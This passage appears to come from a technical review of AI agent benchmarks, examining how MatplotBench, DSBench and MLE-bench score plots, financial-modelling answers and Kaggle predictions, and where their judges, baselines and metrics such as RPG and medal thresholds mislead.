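| 30% | 70 | 0.59 |

A failure rate of 30% is plausible. In tests by You and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced valid images for only 68 and 61 of the 100 tasks when writing plotting code without a scaffold. The agreement on real plots could therefore have been much weaker than 0.876.

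Hostnik and Sokolov calculated an ordinary correlation between human ratings and GPT-4o's scores for individual charts. Ten annotators rated 171 charts from two other datasets, with three ratings per chart, and GPT-4o scored them by MatplotBench's method. The correlation was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.79. This result does not transfer directly to MatplotBench, because many of the charts were simpler and the annotators saw the user's request while GPT-4o did not. With another method, in which the model rates a chart without a reference, the correlation was only 0.46, which suggests that the reference figure helps the judge considerably.

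Even a high correlation leaves some errors undetected. For example, it would not change if GPT-4V scored every plot 15 points too low. The team also calculated it separately for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so it does not show whether the judge favours one model's style over another's, a bias that would matter most on a leaderboard.

### Where MatPlotAgent's gain came from

Yang and colleagues introduced the MatPlotAgent scaffold together with the benchmark. The model first expands the request into detailed instructions, then writes the code and gets up to three attempts to repair errors. A vision model (the critic) compares the draft image with the request and suggests changes, and the first model revises the code. The critic doesn't see the reference figure.

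The team measured the effect of these steps by leaving out the visual feedback, and also tried a second critic, Google's Gemini Pro Vision. GPT-4V scored the plots throughout.

| Setting | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.86 | 38.03 |
| MatPlotAgent without visual feedback | 53.44 | 41.57 |
| MatPlotAgent, Gemini Pro Vision as critic | 56.73 | 43.48 |
| MatPlotAgent, GPT-4V as critic | 61.16 | 47.51 |

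With GPT-4V as the critic, GPT-4 gained 12.30 points, of which 4.58 came from expanded instructions and debugging and 7.72 from visual feedback. The proportions are almost the same for GPT-3.5, which gained 9.48 points, 5.94 of them from visual feedback. In Yang's 2026 rerun, which used a different judge, the small but much newer GPT-5.4-mini scored 59.16 for resemblance without any scaffold.

The scaffold did not help every model equally. CodeLlama-34B, an open model for writing code, scored 2.36 points lower with MatPlotAgent than without it.

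A scaffold can raise the average score by improving the plots or by producing more of them, and the second effect can be large because every missing plot counts as 0. In the tests by You and colleagues, MatPlotAgent increased GPT-4o's valid images from 68 to 95 and its average score from 45.28 to 57.86. If the missing plots all scored 0, the average for a valid image fell from about 67 to 61. The higher overall average is therefore not evidence that MatPlotAgent improved the plots. The lower average per valid image doesn't show that it made them worse either, since the 27 additional images probably came from harder tasks.

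Yang found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini, using the average of the resemblance and rubric scores. The agent produced all 100 plots, and the model without a scaffold produced 95. The agent led by 5.3 points when missing plots counted as 0, and by 1.9 points when only successful plots counted. When prompted to reason step by step, the model produced 93 plots. The agent led this version by 4.9 points when missing plots counted as 0, but trailed it by 0.9 points when only successful plots counted.

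The original study has no such breakdown. Visual feedback requires a draft image, so the 7.72 points it adds for GPT-4 are less likely to come from rescuing failed plots than the 4.58 points from instructions and debugging. But feedback also gives the model more chances to revise its code. A comparison with the same number of revisions but no visual feedback would have shown how much the images contributed.

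Feedback from a poor critic can also lower scores. In *VisJudge-Bench*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried different critics in MatPlotAgent with seven models writing the code. With the small vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the critic, scores were on average 2.39 points lower than without the scaffold. After they trained the same model on human ratings of charts, its feedback raised scores by an average of 6.07 points.

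Some of the harm comes from changing plots that were already good. Yang replaced MatPlotAgent's critic with one that first describes the figure and then lists repairs, and examined 17 plots that came out worse with the new critic. The main problem in 13 was an unnecessary or badly executed repair, and the critic had misread the figure in only three. One sunburst chart lost 76 points after a remark about its styling led to a failed repair. Letting the critic decide that no revision was needed protected some good plots but also blocked useful repairs, and the average score on a sample of 30 tasks fell from 63.72 to 62.19.

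### When the critic and the judge are the same model

GPT-4V's feedback raised GPT-4's score by 4.43 points more than Gemini Pro Vision's did, and GPT-3.5's score by 4.03 points more. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4V was the better critic, but it also gave the scores, and a judge may favour plots that follow its own suggestions. If GPT-4V cannot see a flaw, such as overlapping labels, it will also neither ask for a correction nor deduct points.

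This can explain at most part of the gain, because Gemini's feedback still added 3.29 points for GPT-4 under GPT-4V's scoring. Visual feedback therefore helped even when the critic and the judge were different models. The team could have separated the two explanations for the remaining 4.43 points by having both models judge the plots from both critics. If GPT-4V's feedback had also led to higher scores by a similar margin with Gemini as the judge, it would very probably have been better feedback.

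Later teams often kept the overlap. *PlotGen* (2025), which introduces another plotting agent, used GPT-4V for feedback and followed MatplotBench's scoring method. *CoDA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to run its agent and to judge the results. The agent's evaluator scores each draft and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. Because the same model scores the drafts and the final result, an agent of this kind may adapt its plots to the judge's scoring within a single run. *CoDA*'s overall score also averages code quality and plot quality, so it is not the same measure as the original MatplotBench score.

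Yang checked for this kind of bias with judges from different companies. The new critic raised the rubric scores of Gemini 3 Flash's plots by 8.41 points under GPT-5.4, 7.70 under GPT-4o, and 8.42 under Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged a sample of 30 tasks. The improvement did not depend on the judge and critic being from the same family. The Gemini judge also gave Gemini's original plots a lower average score than those by GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so there was no sign that it favoured plots from its own model family. However, 30 tasks are too few to rule out a small bias, and no people rated the plots.

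### How well newer vision models grade charts

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4V while You and colleagues were running their experiments, so they used GPT-4o as the judge. Other teams have since used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The 2024 human study tested only GPT-4V, so its correlations may not apply to these replacements.

Changing the judge can alter both scores and rankings. In Yang's tests, plots made by GPT-5.4-mini in the MatPlotAgent-style scaffold scored 64.18 for resemblance when GPT-5.4 was the judge and 67.46 when GPT-4o judged the same plots. GPT-5.4 scored step-by-step prompting slightly above no scaffold (60.23 against 59.16), while GPT-4o ranked them the other way round (61.78 against 62.29). A difference of about a point between agents therefore means little, even when the same judge scores both.

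Xie and colleagues tested vision models as judges of general chart quality. They collected 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three crowd workers scored each one from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and experts reviewed the results. On a test set of 648 images, the overall correlation with human scores was 0.482 for GPT-4o and 0.428 for the newer GPT-5. On data fidelity, GPT-5's correlation was 0.255. Most of the models in the study also scored charts higher than humans did. The human average was 3.13, compared with 3.53 for GPT-4o and 3.36 for GPT-5.

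These correlations are much lower than those for MatplotBench's judge, but the task was different. The models had neither a reference chart nor the original data, and several criteria were matters of taste, such as colour harmony. The study is therefore better evidence about vision models used as critics, which also work without a reference, than about MatplotBench's scores.

*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to MatplotBench's setting. Its first test has 1,003 pairs of charts in which one chart has a single deliberate flaw, such as a wrong axis scale or overlapping text. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the better chart both times, which random guessing would do for 25% of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 95.0%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%, and the average for all 26 models was 35.3%. Some weak models chose almost entirely by position.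 DeepSeek-VL, for example, picked the first chart 99.9% of the time. In MatplotBench the agent's figure always comes first, so a preference for one position would affect all agents in the same way.

The second test includes 315 attempts to reproduce a reference chart. Experts had accepted 156 of them as faithful and rejected 159, and the judge also had to accept or reject each one. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts in 75.6% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 74.3%. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 42% of the flawed charts and rejected only 6% of the good ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 16% of the flawed charts and rejected 35% of the good ones.

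The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's results on the two tests suggests that finding one isolated flaw is easier than deciding whether a whole chart is faithful, which is closer to what MatplotBench requires. But MatplotBench's judge gives a score from 0 to 100 rather than a yes or no, so it can deduct a few points for a flaw without rejecting the plot. Averaging over 100 tasks also cancels some random errors, but not a general leniency towards flawed plots, which would make weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are.

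Better judges may reduce the problem. *ChartAnno* (2026), a benchmark for adding annotations to charts, uses GPT-5.4 to rate five separate qualities from 0 to 5, with a reference chart for comparison. GPT-5.4's ratings agreed strongly with human ratings of the same qualities, even for the output of weaker models. Repeating the judgement is less dependable. When Wu and colleagues took a majority vote over up to nine runs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro improved on some tasks, but most of the open models improved little or became slightly worse.

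## DSBench data analysis: financial-modelling questions marked by a language model

The 466 data-analysis questions in DSBench come from ModelOff, a contest in which people competed at financial modelling, whereas GPT-4 wrote the questions in InfiAgent-DABench. Financial modelling means building spreadsheets that calculate how a business or project will perform. Unlike InfiAgent-DABench, DSBench uses a language model to judge whether each answer is right.

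### From a spreadsheet contest to 466 questions

ModelOff had online rounds and an in-person final. In its 2012 notice for students, Monash University described two qualifying rounds, entrants from more than 100 countries and a final in New York. Spataro (2017), in *Excel ModelOff event and innovation*, reports that 16 finalists emerged from thousands of entrants that year, and that a director at Bank of America Merrill Lynch won.

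Corporate Finance Institute's *Modeloff*, a guide for contestants, describes the contest as mostly independent questions that call for small exercises in Excel, so entrants didn't usually build a complete model of a company. The organizers published past questions, which may therefore be in the training data of later language models. Contestants also had to upload some of their worksheets, according to Eloquens' *ModelOff Sample questions*. DSBench grades only the answer, so an agent that reaches the right number through a faulty calculation still gets the point.

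*DSBench* collected 43 challenges, each normally a case description followed by questions, and dropped the five that had no questions. The remaining 38 have 3 to 50 questions each, about 12 on average. The paper's percentages correspond to 141 fill-in questions and 325 multiple-choice questions, of which 164 have four options, 104 have six and 57 have nine. An agent that guessed at random on every multiple-choice question would therefore get 164/4 + 104/6 + 57/9 ≈ 65 right, or 14% of the whole set, which is higher than some of the 2024 scores.

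### What the agent has to read

DSBench questions come with much more material than the single CSV file of InfiAgent-DABench. The agent first reads an introduction that averages 750 words. The team lists the longest as 28,487 words, which must be a mistake, because all 38 introductions together have 28,484. Of the 38 challenges, 28 include at least one Excel workbook, with up to four sheets in a challenge. The introductions contain another 49 tables, as many as 12 in one challenge, and there are five images. Of the ten challenges without a workbook, seven consist of text alone.

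One challenge concerns a power plant that burns wood chip. The introduction covers the plant's capacity, six planned shutdowns, a cap and a floor on the electricity price that rise at different rates, and two suppliers with different terms. One question asks only for the cap price in April 2025. The cap is $70 in 2017 and rises by 2% every January, so the answer is 70 × 1.02⁸ ≈ $82.02, the highest of nine options that are one cent apart. The difficulty is finding the two relevant numbers among dozens of others. GPT-4o answered correctly.

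Other parts of the same challenge require a quarterly forecast of the plant's cash flows over ten years. A contestant could build this forecast once and reuse it for many questions. As the team defines the task, an agent receives the introduction, the files and one question, so it may have to rebuild the forecast for each question.

In another challenge, a household compares electricity contracts using a year of meter readings. The readings are unsorted and badly structured, and the introduction includes an instruction to clean them before analysis. One question is to find the average hourly usage in February, and most of the work is probably cleaning the data. AutoGen, an open-source scaffold in which several model-driven agents converse and run code, failed on this question with GPT-4o as the model.

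One challenge, about a dice game, has no data. The solver must estimate the player's chance of winning by simulating 5,000 games. AutoGen with GPT-4o wrote a short program, got 73.36% and chose "more than 70%", which is correct. The exact probability is about 73.5%, and a simulation of this size is typically off by about 0.6 percentage points. Because the options are ranges, that random error hardly ever changes the answer, so the question doesn't need a fixed random seed.

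### Counting the voters of Delta

One DSBench task concerns an election in the fictional country of Excelstan, which has 1,000 voters and nine districts. Every voter has a district code between 105 and 194. Codes 105 to 114 belong to the district of Alpha, 115 to 124 to Beta, 125 to 134 to Gamma, 135 to 144 to Delta, and so on. The task is to count the voters in Delta, and the nine answer options are the whole numbers from 113 to 121.

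The agent can ignore most of the introduction, which explains how voters rank eight parties. It needs to:

1. open the workbook and find the column of district codes;
2. keep the rows with codes from 135 to 144, including both ends;
3. count those rows and choose the matching option.

This takes one line of pandas or one COUNTIFS formula in Excel. The reference answer is 121, option I, which is plausible because nine equal districts would have about 111 voters each. The agent can also check its work against the options. If it left out code 144 by mistake, it would lose roughly a tenth of Delta's voters and probably get a number below 113, which is not on the list.

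GPT-4o's response lists the nine ranges of codes and then gives every district ten voters. Ten is the number of codes in each range (144 − 135 + 1), not the number of voters with those codes. The nine counts add up to 90, but there are 1,000 voters according to the introduction. The team attributes the error to GPT-4o mistaking district codes for voter IDs. Under either explanation, GPT-4o did not count the rows in the data.

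GPT-4o had no tools in this test. The team had converted the workbook to text and put it in the prompt, so the model would have had to count by reading through the list. The example is therefore weak evidence about data-analysis agents, which can count the items with one line of code.

The example also seems to pair the response with the wrong question. GPT-4o's response is about which district has the fewest voters, and the options it repeats are the district names. The team's discussion describes the question the same way. The response probably belongs to another question in the same challenge, which would require the same count for all nine districts.

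### A grader that answers True or False

GPT-4o is also the grader. It receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's response, and must reply only "True" or "False". Its instructions require the response to contain a clear answer, not just a method or calculation. Since the prompt doesn't include the data or the introduction, the grader can compare the answers but has little basis for checking the analysis.

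This is easier than rating open-ended answers, as GPT-4 did in the pilot by Hu and colleagues, and it makes a separate reformatting step unnecessary. An agent can answer the Delta question with "I", "121" or "there are 121 voters", and a competent judge will accept all three. A simple program might do worse. GPT-4o's response on Excelstan ends by listing every option from A to I without choosing one, so a search for the letter "I" would still find it.

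The fill-in questions give the judge more discretion because the grading prompt has no rule about rounding or units. Suppose the cap-price question had no options and an agent answered "about $82". One judge might accept that as $82.02 rounded, and another might reject it because the cents matter in this question. A checking script with a set tolerance would at least apply the same rule to every agent.

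To validate the judge, *DSBench* sampled 100 answers by GPT-3.5 and had people check GPT-4o's grading of them, and they found no errors. With a true error rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with error rates up to about 3%.

That limit applies only to answers like those in the sample. GPT-3.5 was right on about 20% of the questions, both without tools and in AutoGen, so the sample probably contained about 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. Many of the wrong ones would have been easy to grade, such as a count of ten voters when the reference answer was 121. Finding no errors among 20 correct answers is compatible with the language model marking up to 14% of correct answers wrong.

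This matters more for strong agents. Let *t* be the share of questions an agent truly gets right, β the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

*t*(1 − β) + (1 − *t*)α.

With α = 0, a β of 0.14 lowers the score from 20% to about 17% when *t* = 0.2, and from 90% to about 77% when *t* = 0.9. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o rejects so many correct answers, but the validation can't rule it out. Strong agents also make different mistakes, such as giving an answer in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, or putting the right number next to the wrong letter. A better test would use answers from several agents, include many near misses, and have people grade them before seeing the judge's verdict.

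### Two ways to average, and the scores of 2024

*DSBench* defines two accuracy measures. Let *K* be the number of challenges, *n*ₖ the number of questions in challenge *k*, and *c*ₖ the number the agent gets right.

- Task-level accuracy = Σₖ *c*ₖ / Σₖ *n*ₖ. Every question has the same weight.
- Competition-level accuracy = (1/*K*) Σₖ (*c*ₖ / *n*ₖ). Every challenge has the same weight. "Competition" here means one of the 38 challenges, not a whole ModelOff contest.

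The measures can differ widely because DSBench challenges range from three to 50 questions. The table shows two imaginary agents on a test with one challenge at each end of that range.

| | Right out of 50 | Right out of 3 | Task-level | Competition-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 0 | 75.5% | 40% |
| Agent B | 10 | 3 | 24.5% | 60% |

In the long challenge, each question counts for 1/53 of the task-level score but only 1/100 of the competition-level score. Questions in the same challenge also share an introduction and often a calculation, so one misunderstanding can make many answers wrong. Competition-level accuracy limits how much such a misunderstanding in a long challenge can lower the score, but it gives a lot of weight to each question in a short one.

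The same divergence appears in the real results. GPT-4o in Code Interpreter (OpenAI's tool for running code) and GPT-4o mini without tools each answered 111 questions correctly, a task-level accuracy of 23.82%, but their competition-level accuracies were 22.65% and 14.64%. Competition-level accuracy was lower than task-level accuracy for all 19 combinations of model and scaffold, so the combinations tended to do better on challenges with more questions.

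The best agent in the 2024 tests was GPT-4o in AutoGen, which answered 159 of the 466 questions correctly (34.12%). GPT-4o scored 28.11% without tools and less than that with Code Interpreter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without tools, scored 6.01%. This is less than half of what random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would achieve, so a technical fault or many missing answers are more likely causes than poor analysis. Newer agents have since replaced these models, and reported scores have reached about 90%.

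### The human baseline of 64.06%

The team randomly sampled ten challenges and had people answer the questions. The participants took an average of 18.5 minutes per question and reached a task-level accuracy of 64.06% and a competition-level accuracy of 67.33%. The best agent on the same challenges, GPT-4o in Code Interpreter, scored 33.65%.

The models' scores on the sample show that it had 104 questions. All 19 scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 104. For example, 33.65% is 35/104 and Claude's 0.96% is 1/104. The human score of 64.06% doesn't fit, since 66/104 is 63.46% and 67/104 is 64.42%. The only fraction with a denominator of 104 or less that rounds to 64.06% is 41/64.

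People may therefore have answered only 64 of the 104 questions. If so, the human score on the full sample could be anywhere from 39% (41/104), if the other 40 answers were all wrong, to 78%, if they were all right. The team may instead have averaged several people's scores, although no average over two to seven people who each answered all 104 questions would round to 64.06%. The figure could also be a calculation or printing error.

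The baseline would be imprecise even without this puzzle. For 41 correct answers out of 64, the usual 95% interval runs from about 52% to 75%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 64 questions come from only ten challenges, and questions within a challenge are related.

The choice of challenges also affects comparisons. GPT-4o in Code Interpreter and GPT-4o mini without tools both scored 23.82% on the full set of 466 questions, but they scored 33.65% and 16.35% on the sample of ten challenges. Accuracy also varied strongly with the contest year and the length of the input, so ten random challenges can easily be harder or easier than the rest. An agent's score on the full set is therefore not directly comparable with the human score on the sample.

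We also don't know how skilled the people were. The team calls this work "human labeling", which suggests they were annotators rather than ModelOff finalists. The time they took shows that they made a serious effort, since at 18.5 minutes each, 64 questions take about 20 hours and 104 take about 32. But either an expert building a careful forecast or a beginner looking up financial terms could spend that long on a question.

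OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said that its agent surpassed human performance on DSBench "by a significant margin". The agent's score of about 90% on the data-analysis questions supports this if "human" means the people in the team's sample. The score is above the statistical interval and above the 78% those people would have reached with 40 more correct answers. It doesn't show that the agent would beat a ModelOff finalist or could do a financial analyst's job, which includes deciding what to calculate and building a spreadsheet that colleagues can check.

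Researchers can also compare an agent with people by ranking it among many of them. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data-science competition in which 80 participants in 29 teams submitted results. The organizers ranked each AI system's score among the teams' scores, which shows whether the system would have beaten the typical team or only the weakest. However, the ranking compares AI working alone with people who were free to use AI tools.

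*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, omits a human baseline for two reasons. A human score depends on how experienced the modellers are, how much time they have and whether anyone reviews their work, and a reliable figure for even one such setting would require several qualified people per task. Both reasons apply equally to the 64.06% human score in DSBench. Instead of a baseline, *MBABench-2.0* gives each task a difficulty level and an estimate of how long a human modeller would need.

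## DSBench data modelling: Kaggle tasks scored by predictive performance

The other part of DSBench has 74 prediction tasks from Kaggle competitions, scored by how close the agent's predictions are to the truth. The competitions use different measures, such as error in dollars or the share of correct answers, so DSBench uses a single formula to put them on one scale.

### From 648 competitions to 74 tasks

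Kaggle organizers publish training data with outcomes and test data without them. Teams upload their predictions for the test data, and Kaggle ranks the teams on a leaderboard.

DSBench started with 648 competitions and kept 74 that fit a common format, with a training file, a test file and a sample submission (an example file that shows the required columns). This format makes automatic grading practical but excludes almost nine in ten competitions. Competitions with thousands of images, or in which entrants submit programs instead of predictions, do not easily fit it.

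Kaggle keeps the outcomes for its test data secret, so DSBench splits each original training file into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If a competition published 10,000 training rows, the agent gets 8,000 with outcomes and 2,000 without, and must submit a CSV file of predictions for the 2,000. The grader scores only this file, so the agent can use any method.

DSBench's new split takes its test rows from the training file on Kaggle's website, so the outcomes for those rows are public. An agent with internet access could look up the outcomes instead of predicting them.

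### Task success rate and Relative Performance Gap

One of the two measures DSBench reports is the task success rate, the share of tasks for which the agent produces a valid submission file, regardless of how good the predictions are. An agent that handed in the sample submission every time would have a success rate of 100%.

The Relative Performance Gap (RPG) measures the quality of the predictions. Despite its name, higher is better:

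RPG = (1/*N*) Σᵢ max((*p*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / (*g*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), 0)

- *N* is the number of tasks, here 74.
- *p*ᵢ is the agent's score on task *i*, in the competition's own measure.
- *b*ᵢ is the score of a baseline, the sample submission.
- *g*ᵢ is the best known score for the competition.

The fraction measures how far the agent's score moved from the baseline (0) towards the best known score (1). The team reports the average as a percentage. Three invented tasks show how this works.

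| Task | Baseline *b* | Best known *g* | Agent *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, typical error in thousands of dollars | 80 | 20 | 50 | (50 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.50 |
| Passenger survival, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | (0.92 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.05 |
| Sales forecast, no valid file | – | – | – | 0 |

The RPG is (0.50 + 1.05 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.517, or 51.7%, and the task success rate is 66.7%.

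The same formula works for the house-price task, where a lower error is better, and the survival task, where a higher accuracy is better. When the agent reduces an error, both the numerator and the denominator are negative, so the fraction is positive.

The survival result exceeds 1, but the agent may not be better than the competition's winner. The best known score comes from Kaggle's original test set, while the agent's score comes from rows held out from the original training set, which can be easier to predict. In a sales competition, for example, the original test set might cover the year after the training data, while a random fifth of the training rows would cover the same period as the rest. The agent also trains on only 80% of the original training data, which would tend to lower its score. The size of these two effects can vary by task, so an RPG of 1 is only roughly equivalent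 to winning.

A failed run counts as 0 and stays in the average. If the benchmark left failures out, an agent could raise its score by submitting files only for easy tasks. *Praxist* (2026) tests an agent on MLE-bench, a similar benchmark from OpenAI, and likewise counts every run without a final score as a run without a medal.

The formula also gives 0 to a valid file that is worse than the baseline. An agent with an error of 110 in the house-price task would get (110 − 80) / (20 − 80) = −0.5, which the formula raises to 0. Without this floor, one very bad result could cancel out many good ones. But an agent that produces no file also gets an RPG of 0, so the success rate is needed to tell it apart from one that produces a useless file.

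### Where the scale begins and ends

RPG has a minimum of zero but no maximum. Suppose a task's baseline accuracy is 0.800, the best known score is 0.801, and an agent reaches 0.810 on the new test rows. The agent's result on that task is 10, which adds 13.5 percentage points to its RPG over 74 tasks. A task on which the best entrants barely beat the baseline can therefore outweigh many others.

The score depends just as much on the baseline. In the invented house-price task, predicting the average price for every house might give an error of 80. If the sample submission instead listed a price of zero for every house, its error might be 200. An agent that predicted the average price would then score (80 − 200) / (20 − 200) ≈ 0.67 without learning anything about what makes a house expensive.

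*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses a related scale for tasks from MLE-bench, running from a "do-nothing" score to a perfect score, such as an error of zero. The position of a gold medal on this scale varies widely. In one competition with data on chatbots, doing nothing gives a log loss (a measure of error for predicted probabilities) of 1.096, and the threshold for gold is 0.984, which is about 10% of the way to a perfect score. In a May 2022 competition with tabular data, the threshold is 99.65% of the way.

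An agent with a log loss of 1.04 in the chatbot competition would score 0.05 if a score of 1 required perfect predictions, but 0.50 if it required only reaching the gold threshold. DSBench's use of the best known score as the top of the scale therefore works well for tasks with a lot of unavoidable uncertainty. However, it makes the scale depend on how good the human entrants were, so a score of 1 is easier to reach in a competition with few strong entrants.

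The choice of error measure can also change the score. The house-price agent scores 0.50 if the competition uses root mean squared error. With mean squared error, which ranks submissions in the same order, it would score (50² − 80²) / (20² − 80²) = 0.65. An RPG of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an agent has half of any particular skill, and RPG is more useful for comparing agents on the same tasks than for describing one agent.

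### Failed runs and weak models

An agent can have a low RPG because it often fails to produce a valid file or because its predictions are poor. Dividing RPG by the task success rate gives the agent's average result on the tasks where it produced a valid file. The published results for three OpenAI models show the use of this calculation and its main weakness.

| Model | Valid files | Task success rate | RPG | RPG ÷ success rate |
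|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65 of 74 | 87.84% | 45.52 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53 of 74 | 71.62% | 34.74 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 of 74 | 8.11% | 6.02 | 74.2 |

GPT-4 led GPT-4o by 10.8 points on RPG but by only 3.3 points per valid file. If GPT-4o had produced 65 valid files with the same average quality, its RPG would have been 42.6. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from missing files. To improve GPT-4o's score, it would have been better to investigate why its runs failed than to teach it better modelling techniques.

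This calculation assumes that the 12 additional files would have been as good as the others, which is optimistic if GPT-4o failed on the hardest tasks. The two models also produced valid files for different sets of tasks (65 and 53 out of 74). These sets must share at least 44 tasks but could otherwise differ.

The quotient can be misleading when a model produces few valid files. GPT-3.5 has the highest of the three models, at 74.2 points per valid file, but this average covers only six tasks. Those tasks were probably among the easiest, and one result above 1 could have raised the average considerably. A fair comparison would use only the tasks on which all three models succeeded, of which there are at most six.

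The abstract of *DSBench* gives an RPG of 34.74% for "the best agent", which is GPT-4o, the model with the best result on the data-analysis questions. GPT-4 had a higher RPG, 45.52%. Readers who take 34.74% as the best modelling result of 2024 will therefore overestimate the progress since then.

### The human baseline of 65.02

The human RPG of 65.02 comes from public Kaggle notebooks (shared documents that contain code and its results). The team ran these on the new split rather than having people do the tasks, and got results for 22 competitions whose notebooks still ran.

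Old code often stops working when its libraries change, so the notebooks that still run may be more recent or simpler than the rest, and their competitions may be easier than the other 52. Some people also improve a notebook for weeks with feedback from the leaderboard, while others publish a short tutorial for beginners. The 65.02 figure averages over whichever of these the team happened to use.

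The human average also excluded notebooks that no longer ran, while an agent's failed run counted as 0. The human figure is therefore more comparable to GPT-4's average of 51.8 points per valid file than to its RPG of 45.52. Using the valid-file average narrows the apparent gap from 19.5 points to 13.2. The best comparison would use GPT-4's results on the same 22 competitions.

The average is also imprecise because it covers only 22 tasks. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points across individual results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52 to 78, so an agent with an RPG of 70 has not clearly outperformed even this group of notebooks.

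### Medals as a score

MLE-bench compares agents with the people who took part in each competition, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline. Its main measure is the share of tasks on which an agent would earn at least a bronze medal. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), machine-learning engineers chose its 75 competitions by hand from 586 candidates. An experienced engineer would need under two hours for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38 and more than ten hours for 15. Agents have 24 hours per task. The 22 easiest tasks make up MLE-bench Lite.

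The thresholds follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

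Medals are easy to interpret, but some are harder to win than others. Fifth place was enough for gold in a competition on detecting insults with 50 teams. In a competition on telling icebergs from ships with 3,330 teams, gold required finishing in the top 16, or the top 0.5%.

Medals also ignore score differences that fall between thresholds, and they can separate scores that are nearly equal. In the May 2022 tabular competition, gold required a score of 0.99823 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. An agent scoring 0.99800 would miss gold, even though its improvement over random guessing was 99.95% of the improvement required. A scale like RPG would treat the two scores as practically equal, which they are for most users.

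MLE-bench shares a weakness with DSBench. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that it too splits each competition's training data into new training and test sets. MLE-bench then compares an agent's score on the new test set with a medal threshold based on human competitors' scores on the original one. If the new test set is easier, the agent may win a medal it would not have won on Kaggle.

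*MLE-World* (2026), which ran several agents three times on each task, shows how medals can mislead. The agent Base AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its runs and Fusion in 5.9%. But Fusion produced valid files more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its average rank among the human entrants was 10.4 percentile points higher. One run changed an agent's gold rate by 2.0 points, which implies about 51 runs per agent, so Base AIDE won six gold medals and Fusion three. A single task supplied 17 of the comparison's 31 gold medals, and nine tasks produced no medals. *MLE-World* therefore uses average percentile as its main measure.

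Agents now win medals on most of MLE-bench. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 tasks, including 35 within the first four hours. Its rate for a single run is lower. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a higher rate, 85.71%, but this is six medals on seven selected tasks from MLE-bench Lite, with one run each. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

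The scaffold also affects these results. In *MLExpert* (2026), the model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 36.4% of its attempts at MLE-bench Lite with the Claude Code scaffold and 47.0% with another. With the higher-scoring scaffold, it beat the median human entrant in 66.7% of attempts, so about a fifth of its attempts beat the median but earned no medal.

### Giving credit above the human reference

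A pass mark such as a medal threshold also gives an agent that easily beats it no more credit than one that barely reaches it. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined how much this matters by re-scoring published runs from several benchmarks. They sorted the top ten models on each benchmark into tiers of statistically indistinguishable models.

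Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. The official scores divide the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether a model beat the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median. Adding partial credit for scores below the median still left them in one tier. The three tiers returned only when models also received credit for how far they beat the median.

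Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score was a poor substitute. It separated the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task, because a fixed threshold distinguishes only models whose ability is near it.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. Let *J* be the quantity a task measures, such as running time, with a baseline *J*_base and a strong human or expert reference *J*_ref. Let *G* be 1 if the result passes a validity check and 0 if it does not. The score is

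*s* = *G* · min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base))).

If the baseline program takes 80 seconds and the reference takes 40, an agent's program that takes 20 seconds scores 2, because it has halved the time twice. One that takes 5 seconds has halved it four times, but the formula limits its score to 3. On a linear scale like RPG, the same programs would score 1.5 and 1.875.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio *x* = *J*/*J*_base. Credit for successive improvements should also add up, so *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of log *x*. Dividing by the logarithm of the reference's ratio gives the reference a score of 1.

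The upper limit of 3 prevents a few tasks from dominating the average. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making software faster, one expert solution was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a limit, this task would have made up a third of the total score. If RPG used the same limit, no task could add more than 3/74, or about 4.1 percentage points.

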